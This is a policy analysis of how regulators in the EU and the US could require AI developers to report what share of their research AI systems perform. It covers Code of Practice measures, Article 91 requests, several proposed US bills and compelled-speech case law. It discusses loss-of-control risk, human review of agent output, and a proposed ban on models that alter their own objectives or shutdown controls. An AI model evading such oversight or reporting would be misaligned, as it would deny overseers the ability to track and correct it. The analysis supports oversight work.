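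A company could also use its tiers to commit to measuring how much of its research AI does. It must define the tiers by what its models can do, but it may add "other suitable metrics". For example, it could decide that it reaches a higher tier for loss of control when AI leads more than half of its research tasks and people review less than a tenth of the results. It would then need to track both numbers to follow its own framework. A company could make a similar promise in its framework under SB 53, and it would have just as little reason to volunteer this one.

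### Contents of the Model Report

Measure 7.1 comes closest to requiring the figure. It requires a description of the model's past and expected uses, "including" its use in developing other models. Under the chapter's glossary, items after "including" are the minimum, so a signatory can't leave that use out. But the description doesn't need a number. The invented developer could write that its staff use the model to draft code, run experiments and lead many research tasks under supervision, which would be true whether AI led 25 per cent of the tasks or 50.

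Any number in a Model Report would also cover only one model. Of the 2,000 tasks that AI leads at the invented developer, a competitor's model leads 600 and an unreleased in-house model leads 900. If a single released model leads the other 500, the figure in its Model Report would be 12.5 per cent of all research tasks. When the company sells the unreleased model, that model's report would have to describe how staff used it before release, so the AI Office would learn about the 900 tasks only then. Neither report would cover the 600 tasks led by the competitor's model.

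Measure 7.3 partly fills that gap. The developer must outline the "techniques and assets" it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including other AI models and systems. The glossary defines "AI model" broadly here, so it includes a competitor's coding agent or a small in-house tool. A plan to raise AI's share of research from 25 to 50 per cent would fit in this outline. The Code treats information about future business as subject to change, so a company would face little risk if it missed its forecast.

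The strongest textual argument for requiring a figure for AI's share of research rests on Measure 7.5, which requires the report to contain the information the AI Office needs to understand whether a model's development or use materially changes the systemic risk landscape. The examples given are technical, such as a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency, or written reasoning that people find harder to follow. But they are only examples, and the Code calls for signatories to interpret it according to its purpose. If AI's share of research doubled within three months, a statement that staff now use the model more would hardly help the AI Office understand the change. However, the company makes the first judgement about what is material, and could decide that the share has no bearing on risk.

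### Updates and confidentiality

A signatory must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. One listed example is a material change in how people use the model. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an update at least every six months, while the state laws normally require their confidential summaries every three months.

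The six-month rule has a gap that matters for research automation, because a company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. The invented developer could double the work it gives to the same model without having to update its report under this rule, provided it gave the model no new tools. It would have to update the report only if the extra reliance undermined its case that the risk was acceptable.

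The company normally sends the AI Office the full report by the day of release, with redactions only where national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer, but it must first send an interim report that includes the information under Measure 7.5. It must send any updates within five business days of approving them.

Signatories must publish a summary of a Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and request only the data they strictly need. If a Model Report included the percentage of research done by AI, probably only the AI Office would see that figure unless the company chose to publish it.

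### Signatories and companies that refuse

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same reporting commitments on systemic risk as the others. The chapter matters to only a few of these companies, because most probably don't have a model with systemic risk. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Meta was the most notable company to have declined as of January 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

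Companies that don't sign the Code can use "other appropriate methods" to show compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). They would probably have to compare their own measures with the Code's and justify the differences. Meta, which didn't sign, has no duty to follow Measure 7.1, so it could omit its models' role in research from its documents. It would then have to persuade the AI Office that it had properly assessed the risk of loss of control without considering that role.

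Signing the Code gives companies legal certainty that non-signatories don't get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The act lets the Commission consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's opening pages, so even a signatory with a complete Model Report may get further questions.

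### The first requests for information

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on companies' goodwill to see their most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that, as of May, OpenAI had offered access to its new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. But after four or five meetings with Anthropic, the Commission still couldn't say whether it would get access to Mythos.

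The Commission used its new powers within weeks of getting them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably more reliable because Mätzler represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office.

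Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers the Commission hasn't named and covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks on compliance. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) instead describes replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. None of these accounts mentions research automation, although a question about monitoring could easily lead to it.

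There is some doubt about how binding these requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that when the AI Office investigates AI systems, companies may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Under Article 91, though, providers of general-purpose models "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, so a developer that relied on the title and sent nothing would be taking a considerable risk.

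The Commission has since sounded tougher. When asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Arab 48 reported that officials were still reviewing the companies' replies. As of early December, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine or a formal finding against any of the companies.

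### Asking for the figure under Article 91

The quickest way to find out how much of a provider's research is done by AI would be to ask the provider. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the documents a provider has drawn up under the act, and any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies. According to Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information sought, set a deadline and warn of the fines. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the request is made.

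The purpose would be to check the company's assessment of loss-of-control risk. If the invented developer had rated that risk as low because people supervise its agents closely, the AI Office could reasonably ask how many research tasks the agents lead and how many of the results people review. The question would be harder to justify as general research into the pace of AI progress, because the information has to be necessary for assessing compliance.

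A company might answer that it has never calculated the share. Article 91 clearly covers facts the company already holds, but it is less clear that the Commission could make it build a new measurement system. The AI Office could instead ask for raw records, such as a list of research tasks with the staff and agents assigned to each, or the computing power spent on internal agents. It could then calculate the share itself, using the same method for every developer, so companies would not be tempted to choose the most flattering definition. The state agencies can't calculate the share from the summaries they get.

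Developers would object to handing over such detailed records, and they could cite Article 78, which lets officials request only what is strictly necessary. A request for totals by month and type of task would be easier to defend than one for every record.

The penalties are much larger than in California or New York. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) stresses that the AI Act's maximum fine also applies to misleading answers. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that maximum of 3 per cent would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest estimate with a clearly explained method should be fairly safe from a fine.

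If the company's answers are not enough, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation of a model under Article 92. That would show what the model can do, but probably not how much of the company's research it does. An employee who knew that the company had left a research team out of its answers could help more by reporting it. Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool.

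Each request covers one company at one time. To build up a series like Anthropic's, the Commission would have to repeat the request and justify it each time. The Commission can also only request information within the AI Act's scope, so the dispute about unreleased models would return as soon as a developer refused to discuss one. The AI Office might avoid that dispute by asking how a model already on the market was developed, since Article 55 covers risks that stem from development.

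### Revising the Code

A revised Code could make it routine for companies to report AI's share of their research. Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes "as appropriate". It also provides for key performance indicators and for regular reports from companies on what their measures have achieved. AI's share of research could be one such indicator. The smallest change would be to add a few words to Measure 7.1, so that the description of a model's use in research included the percentage of research tasks the model had led since the last report. An appendix would define a task and what counts as leading one.

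The Safety and Security chapter sets no date for its review. The Wikipedia article says that the AI Office will update the Code continuously, but no revision of this chapter appears to be under way. The first version took a little over nine months, from an opening meeting at the end of September 2024 to publication on 10 July 2025. At that pace, a full revision begun in January 2027 would be ready in October. Adding a single item should take less time, though it would involve the same argument over definitions.

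The main weakness of this route is that the Code is voluntary. Companies could refuse to accept the new version, and Meta and the Chinese developers would stay outside it. Bertuzzi reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the original, and a new item about something as sensitive as research methods would probably revive that complaint. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which already publish their own figures, might prefer a common definition that also applied to Google, Microsoft and xAI.

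This may be possible without changing the text. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently, according to the Commission page that AI for Less Suffering quotes. Its members could agree that a proper description under Measure 7.1 includes a percentage, and agree on how to calculate it. Such an agreement would be easier to reach than a revision, but also easier to abandon.

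### Standards and guidance

The Commission could also ask the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard for assessing systemic risk that includes a method for measuring AI's share of research. A company that followed the standard would be presumed to comply with the act, which is more than the Code offers. Standards bodies are used to settling the kind of detail this measurement depends on, such as when one task ends and the next begins.

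But standards take a long time to develop. The EU recently postponed the act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. One reason was that the standards companies needed were not ready. By the time a standard on research automation existed, developers might have changed their research methods several times. Companies would also be free to ignore it and show compliance in another way.

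Guidance from the Commission would be much faster. The guidelines on general-purpose models went from a consultation draft in April 2025 to a final text on 18 July. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that they aren't binding but show how the Commission will interpret the act when enforcing it. New guidelines could explain that a sound assessment of loss of control should state how much research AI systems perform and how much of it people check. They could also state whether the Commission considers research agents "essential" for providing a product.

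Guidance would carry extra weight for signatories, because the Code says that its Safety and Security chapter is to be interpreted "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". If the guidance said that a description of a model's use in research should include a percentage, a signatory that left it out would struggle to claim it had followed Measure 7.1. A company that had not signed the Code could still argue that the Commission had added a new duty rather than explaining an existing one. The EU's Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the act means, might agree.

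## United States federal proposals that ask for the figure directly

The EU's AI Office already has the power to ask a developer how much of its research is done by AI. Members of Congress and policy groups have proposed writing that question into US federal law. One bill would let government evaluators ask for a company's own figures during tests the company has agreed to. An advocacy group's plan would require the largest developers to file measurements every quarter. Other bills address the subject indirectly, through audits, licences or a ban. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

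### A condition on voluntary testing

Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat from California, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican from North Carolina, announced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act at the end of August 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests some new models before release. Developers take part voluntarily under a memorandum of understanding. The bill would let NIST sign such an agreement only if the developer promised to answer questions about AI's role in building the model.

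The wording appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a four-page text dated 20 August. As part of the evaluation, the director of NIST could ask how far the developer used AI "to facilitate or conduct research on or development of" the model. The bill gives three examples of what the director could request:

- a metric that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business
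- an estimate of how far AI did the work "without human review"
- a description of the method behind that estimate

The list follows the words "such as", so the director could request other information too. The first example would cover figures like Anthropic's 26 per cent or OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays, along with any less favourable measures the companies have not published. A developer that had never measured anything might answer that it had no metrics to disclose, but it would probably still have to estimate its unreviewed work if NIST asked, because the limit to the ordinary course of business applies only to existing metrics.

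The question covers any AI system, so an answer, unlike SB 53's summaries, would include research done by a competitor's model. But it covers only the research behind the model under test. Suppose 1,000 of the invented developer's 4,000 research tasks went into its next model, and AI led 700 of them. AI leads 50 per cent of tasks across the company, but the developer would report 70 per cent to NIST. If people checked the results of 500 of the 700, AI did the other 200, or 20 per cent of the 1,000, without review. If staff only skimmed an agent's summary for 300 of those 500, the developer could truthfully report either 20 or 50 per cent as done without review, because the bill doesn't define review.

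The bill's effect would depend largely on whether NIST chose to ask for the figure, since the director could sign agreements for years without requesting it. The bill sets no deadline for an answer, no penalty for a poor one and no duty to publish the results. It bars only new agreements that lack the condition, so existing ones could presumably continue unchanged. It also applies only to NIST, so another agency could test a model under its own arrangement without asking anything about research.

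A separate clause covers trends in AI capabilities, including the ability to do AI research autonomously. MeriTalk reports that the bill would direct NIST's AI centre to track these trends, but the bill's official title uses the weaker word "authorize". The clause also refers to the information, "if any", that developers disclose, which suggests that the drafters expected developers to disclose nothing under some agreements.

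Every evaluation would also have to test whether the model can do AI research by itself. This would let NIST compare what a model can do with what its developer lets it do. If a model could lead most research tasks but led only a tenth of them, officials would know in advance that the company could quickly raise AI's share of the research by changing its policy.

Rep. George Whitesides said that "Washington is essentially flying blind on how fast this handoff is happening". His office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* adds that the public does not always see the largest companies' most advanced systems. According to MeriTalk, he also presented the bill as a response to Pacing the Frontier, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to find ways to manage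 increasingly automated AI development.

Harrigan's office emphasised that NIST evaluations would remain voluntary and that companies would face no new mandates. That probably helps the bill with Republicans, but a company that disliked the question could decline the whole evaluation, and the government would lose the safety test as well as the figure. The risk is smaller while companies value the tests. Sam Altman called the federal review of OpenAI's Astra model "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but a company with more to hide might value such tests less.

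PolicyRisk's legislative tracker lists the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as H.R. 10180, with a status of introduced, the first stage in the House.

### Quarterly filings modelled on company accounts

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law that the Washington advocacy group published in August, would not give developers that choice. It would cover any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year. California and New York instead identify large developers by revenue. The spending test would include a young company with rich investors and almost no sales. The blueprint would also expressly cover models used only inside the company, which would avoid the argument over release that arises under the EU's rules.

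The group, known as ARI, models its reporting scheme on the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. Those companies report their finances on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters and disclose major events in between on Form 8-K. AI developers would file a report on the automation of their research every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change.

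Automated research is one of five risks that every developer's safety framework would have to address, alongside weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. It is the only one with its own filings, partly because of two concerns ARI has. ARI fears that automation will advance faster than the government can write and review standards, and that reporting will be harder to start once human oversight has shrunk. ARI adds that the evidence on whether automated research accelerates itself or stalls is now held by companies that have reasons to keep it private.

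The statute would name four broad categories of research activity and leave the detailed measurement rules to a regulator. The main number in each category would be the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as the hours human researchers would have needed for the same work, but only as a supplement. The reasoning is that an inspector can check computing logs, while an estimate of human hours rests largely on the company's judgement.

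Even with logs, the share depends on what counts as autonomous work. In the first quarter of the running example, the invented developer spent $3.6 billion on computing power for research, including $400 million to run agents for its staff, which gives a share of 11 per cent. But agents also launch experiments, which can use far more computing power than the agents themselves. If $1.2 billion of the remaining spending went to experiments that agents launched without asking anyone, and that counted as autonomous work, the share would be 44 per cent. The blueprint leaves the regulator to decide whether to count such experiments.

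Each filing would also describe how well people oversee the automated work. One part is a rate, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. The other is a test with four conditions:

- people can and do intervene before an AI system's output enters the wider research
- the volume and speed of output leave time to assess each action properly
- supervisors have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe
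- the review procedures keep people in control of decisions

The second condition matters because even a perfect review rate can mean little. A reviewer who receives 300 outputs in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each, so a company could truthfully report that people examined 100 per cent of the outputs and still fail the test.

Most of this would stay confidential. The government would publish an aggregate report each year, and companies would publish summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. Chan and colleagues also favoured confidential reporting with public totals, so the main difference is that ARI's scheme would be legally binding.

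Developers would face penalties for knowingly filing false statements or failing to keep the required records, but not for errors they corrected themselves in good faith. ARI adds that no developer should be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. This partly addresses the worry that companies would understate automation for fear of intervention, but the information in a filing could still lead to stricter reporting duties and be used to judge whether the company had followed its own framework.

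The four-day filing would work better for sudden changes than for gradual ones. If a company gave a new model control of its training runs, the change would have a clear date. The hypothetical developer's share of AI-led tasks doubled over three months, and perhaps nobody would have called the change material on any particular day. The next quarterly filing would include the increase.

ARI's blueprint is a non-binding starting point for legislation, and the group says its support for any bill will depend on the wording. ARI was still promoting the idea on 26 October, when DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on an ARI framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

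### Audits, licences and a ban

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has more political backing than either of these plans. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set duties that vary with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and model cards, which are short public documents describing a model. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, a new under secretary of commerce could license the organisations that assess developers. The commerce secretary could also suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

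An auditor working under the original bill might come across a company's figures on research automation, but Trahan now wants to address the subject directly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was reworking the bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which the roundup describes as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. If the redraft used that definition, it could miss much of the research that now involves AI, since Anthropic's largest category is work that AI does under close human direction. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him, so the bill could lose its Republican lead sponsor over the addition.

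Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* on 24 September that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford were introducing a transparency bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. The bill would produce a figure for how much of these companies' research AI does only if the requirements covered how they do research.

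Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act already lets the FTC order companies to file special reports on their business practices. Without waiting for Congress, the commission could use that power to ask several developers what share of their research is done by AI, with one definition for all of them. The result would probably be a single study, though, while a statute could require regular reports.

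Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would mainly require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. That information might mention AI agents that helped run the training. But the review would concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and because it is tied to release, it would probably not cover a model the company kept for its own researchers.

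As of 29 September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned to introduce the Human Control Over AI Act, which would go much further than requiring disclosure. According to a summary described in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to it.

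Such a ban would need a measurement of research automation more than any of the disclosure bills would, because someone would have to decide when a company had broken it. By Anthropic's own August figures, a quarter of its research would have violated a ban on AI leading the work, but none would have violated a ban on AI working alone. Auditors inside the company could inspect its records without needing a percentage from the developer, but they would still need a definition of what the ban covers.

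### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | Figure or narrative | Compulsory or on request | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Existing metrics, plus an estimate of unreviewed work and its method | On request, from developers that accept NIST testing | During an evaluation | Introduced in the House |
| ARI blueprint | Computing shares and review rates, plus an account of oversight | Compulsory | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | Policy paper |
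| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan would revise it | Disclosure and audits, with the form still open | Compulsory | Still open | Original introduced, revision under way |
| American AI Security Act | Information on training, tests and plans | Compulsory | Before release | Introduced in the House |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Inspection by auditors on site | Compulsory | Continuous | Planned as of late September |

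Timing matters because AI's share can climb as steeply as Claude's did at Anthropic between March and August. Quarterly filings would have given the government figures for the end of March, June and September, so officials would have seen the climb as it happened. Under the Whitesides bill, they would have had one only if a model came up for testing in those months and NIST asked for the figure, which would have covered only the research behind that model.

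One advantage of requests is that an evaluator can change the question when the research changes. A form designed around computing shares in 2027 may miss what matters in 2029. ARI tries to allow for this by fixing only the broad categories in statute and leaving the rest to regulators, who would have to keep the rules up to date.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report with 23 recommendations from the think tank Institute for Progress, instead proposes that companies and industry bodies publicly share information on trends in research automation. Congress would require transparency about how companies manage the risks of that automation, along with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Any percentage would be part of the voluntary trend data, while the law would mostly require descriptions. One of the report's criteria is to avoid creating a regulatory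 apparatus that is likely to be misused, and a narrower law gives officials less to misuse. But the public would still depend on the figures companies choose to publish.

### The case against compulsory reporting

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Under the order, the framework for this access would not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. According to CBS News, Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. CBS News also reports that the White House finished the framework by the beginning of August but had not published it. Companies don't have to say whether they took part.

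In September, after several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, Trump asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress can't rush AI legislation.

These arguments work better against licences and bans than against a quarterly report. Reporting a figure doesn't stop a company from training a model, and measuring it costs little for a company that spends billions of dollars on research. Someone who thinks the danger is a hoax might welcome the figures if they showed that automation had stalled.

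Staying ahead of China is an aim throughout the administration's policy, and it supports a better objection. ARI's filings would put detailed breakdowns of every leading American developer's computing power in one government system. A foreign intelligence service that broke into that system would get information it now has to steal from each company separately. ARI proposes security controls to match the sensitivity of the filings, but it doesn't claim that they would prevent every breach.

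Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the administration's AI policy task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he argues for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue that keeps the government informed without holding developers back. Experience partly supports him, since by the state's own account, California's subpoenas got much less out of OpenAI than METR got from Anthropic through cooperation. But Anthropic also chose what METR could publish, and a company with no duty to report can stop cooperating whenever its figures become embarrassing. Clayton himself favours more than voluntary cooperation in one area, as his task force is considering mandatory reporting of incidents.

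The companies have supported some disclosure requirements. OpenAI has asked for a legal duty to publicly track progress towards self-improvement. Anthropic began circulating a draft bill in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The government would need a judge's approval to block a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

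Developers have more reason to oppose a fixed method than to oppose reporting itself, because their measures are still at an early stage. If a rule fixed a method too early, companies could have to spend years reporting a number their own researchers no longer believed. That is a fair reason to let a regulator revise the method, but a weaker one for letting each company choose its own.

### The new Congress

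Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They would face a friendlier House and Senate. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Whitesides also co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a cross-party group of more than two dozen House members who plan to help write and advance AI bills.

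The president can still veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even an ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, including four Republicans. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. These vote thresholds favour the Whitesides bill, which has a Republican co-sponsor and creates no mandate. A compulsory scheme like ARI's would be harder to pass unless the administration changed its mind. Clayton's task force has until 1 February, 120 days from 4 October, to send Trump its recommendations.

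The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes that Congress start with a committee drawn from both chambers. The liberal think tank argues that the potential threat from automated AI research is significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint committee could bring together questions that now fall to several committees, such as commerce, science and intelligence. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had declined in October to rule one out. Senate Democrats kept Chuck Schumer, who hadn't taken a position, as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee.

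Congress can ask for the figure once without a new law or the president's signature. Standing committees can subpoena documents for their legislative work, and Democrats will chair them from January. A chair could demand the internal data behind the figures Anthropic and OpenAI have published on how much of their research AI does. A subpoena to Google, whose published figure covers code across the whole company, would reveal more. Any subpoena would get only the records a company already has, under the company's own definitions.

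## Compelled speech, trade secrets and federal preemption

A law that required every large developer to calculate and report AI's share of its research each quarter would go further than a subpoena, and a developer that disliked it would probably sue. The developer could claim that the state was forcing it to speak, that the figure was a trade secret, or that federal law overrode the state's. The free-speech claim has the most case law behind it, much of it recent and some unsettled.

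### The tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and courts treat a company's compulsory disclosures as speech. Whether a disclosure law survives a challenge depends heavily on which of three tests the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe strict scrutiny as the default for laws that dictate what somebody must say. Under this test, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Commercial speech, such as advertising, gets intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires the law to directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary.

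The test that favours the government most comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement didn't mention that clients who lost might owe court costs. Under this test, a state may require commercial speech to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts uphold most disclosure laws that they review under this test.

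The word "uncontroversial" became much more important in 2018, when the Supreme Court decided *NIFLA v. Becerra*. California had required crisis pregnancy centres, which counsel women against abortion, to post notices about their services and the state's. The court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies now argue that *Zauderer*'s easier test doesn't apply even to plain facts if they concern a disputed subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, upheld a city's warning about mobile phone radiation because the warning didn't make shops take sides in a heated political controversy. But it rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

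In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a compulsory report to the state was not commercial speech. California required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court reasoned that this made companies describe their practices in the state's terms and implicitly take a position on how to moderate contested content. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

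Other rulings within the circuit show what courts there accept.

| Law | What companies had to disclose | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's social media law (2024) | Definitions of hate speech, misinformation and similar categories | Strict | Blocked |
| California's children's online safety law (2024) | Their own view of the risks to children | Strict | Blocked |
| Oregon's drug-pricing law (2025) | Prices, costs, profits and reasons for price rises | Intermediate | Upheld |
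| California's emissions law, own operations and purchased energy (2026) | Measured emissions | Intermediate | In force |
| California's emissions law, suppliers and customers (2026) | Estimates of other companies' emissions | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
| California's climate-risk law (2026) | Expected financial risks and plans | Strict | Likely unconstitutional |
| California's training-data law (2026, trial court) | Summary of training data | Intermediate | In force, appeal pending |

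The three climate rulings come from one decision on 9 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished reports of past emissions from predictions about future legislation, lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation. It considered the predictions subjective judgements on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state had prescribed. The decision concerned a preliminary injunction, so the trial court could still reach a different result on a fuller record.

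### Is the share a fact?

AI's share of research depends on how it is defined, as a company's carbon footprint does. California's emissions law requires companies to follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard that involves many choices. For example, a company's reported emissions from purchased electricity can depend on whether it uses the local grid's average emissions or the contracts it has signed. Mondaq's *District Court Rejects First Amendment Challenge To California Climate Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that the trial judge still treated emissions data as purely factual and uncontroversial. The Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test, and the requirements to report emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy survived that too.

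The weak point of the comparison is that companies had used the Greenhouse Gas Protocol for years before California required it, while AI developers have no such standard. The invented developer's first-quarter share was 25 per cent by tasks but just under 8 per cent by human hours. If the state chose the first measure, the company could complain that it had to announce that AI led a quarter of its research when it believed the true figure was under 8 per cent. It would cite *X Corp.* and argue that the state had again forced a company to speak in the state's words.

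A state could avoid much of this by asking for counts instead of a conclusion: how many tasks staff completed, in how many of them an agent worked without a person stepping in, and how many of the results somebody checked. The company could add its own explanation. Neutral labels would also help. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down a requirement that companies say their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free", because the phrase implied moral responsibility for the war in the Congo. A heading such as "research no longer under human control" would be open to the same challenge, while "tasks completed without human intervention" would be much safer.

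It is harder to predict whether a court would find the subject controversial. A judge who looked only at the number, such as spending on computing power, would probably call it uncontroversial. One who looked at the reason for collecting it might not, because people disagree about whether self-improving AI is dangerous. In the Oregon case, the trial judge refused to use *Zauderer* because drugmakers had to justify themselves on a controversial topic. Intermediate scrutiny therefore seems the most likely test for a figure on research automation in California.

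An appeal over New York's law would go to the Second Circuit, which isn't bound by any of these rulings. In 2009 it applied *Zauderer* and upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants display calorie counts, so New York would start with more favorable precedent.

The figure gets intermediate scrutiny only if it counts as commercial speech. Information about how a company built a product can qualify, but a company-wide share of research doesn't describe any one product. The climate ruling helps because the majority accepted emissions from a whole company's operations as relevant to investors. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that Judge Bennett dissented in part, reasoning that these figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. A figure for the research behind one model, as in the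 Whitesides bill, would avoid his objection more easily.

In its ruling on suppliers' emissions, the court objected that companies would have to collect data that others held or rely on rough estimates. But a developer that buys a competitor's coding agent can count the tasks it gives to that agent, much as a factory can read its electricity meter. The 600 tasks that a competitor's model led at the invented developer should therefore be closer to purchased energy than to suppliers' emissions.

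Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would also need evidence that requiring the figure advances its purpose. California lost on suppliers' emissions partly because it submitted no evidence that reporting them would reduce emissions. A developer would object that a low share can be riskier than a high one if nobody reviews the AI's work, so the state would do better to ask for the rate of human review as well.

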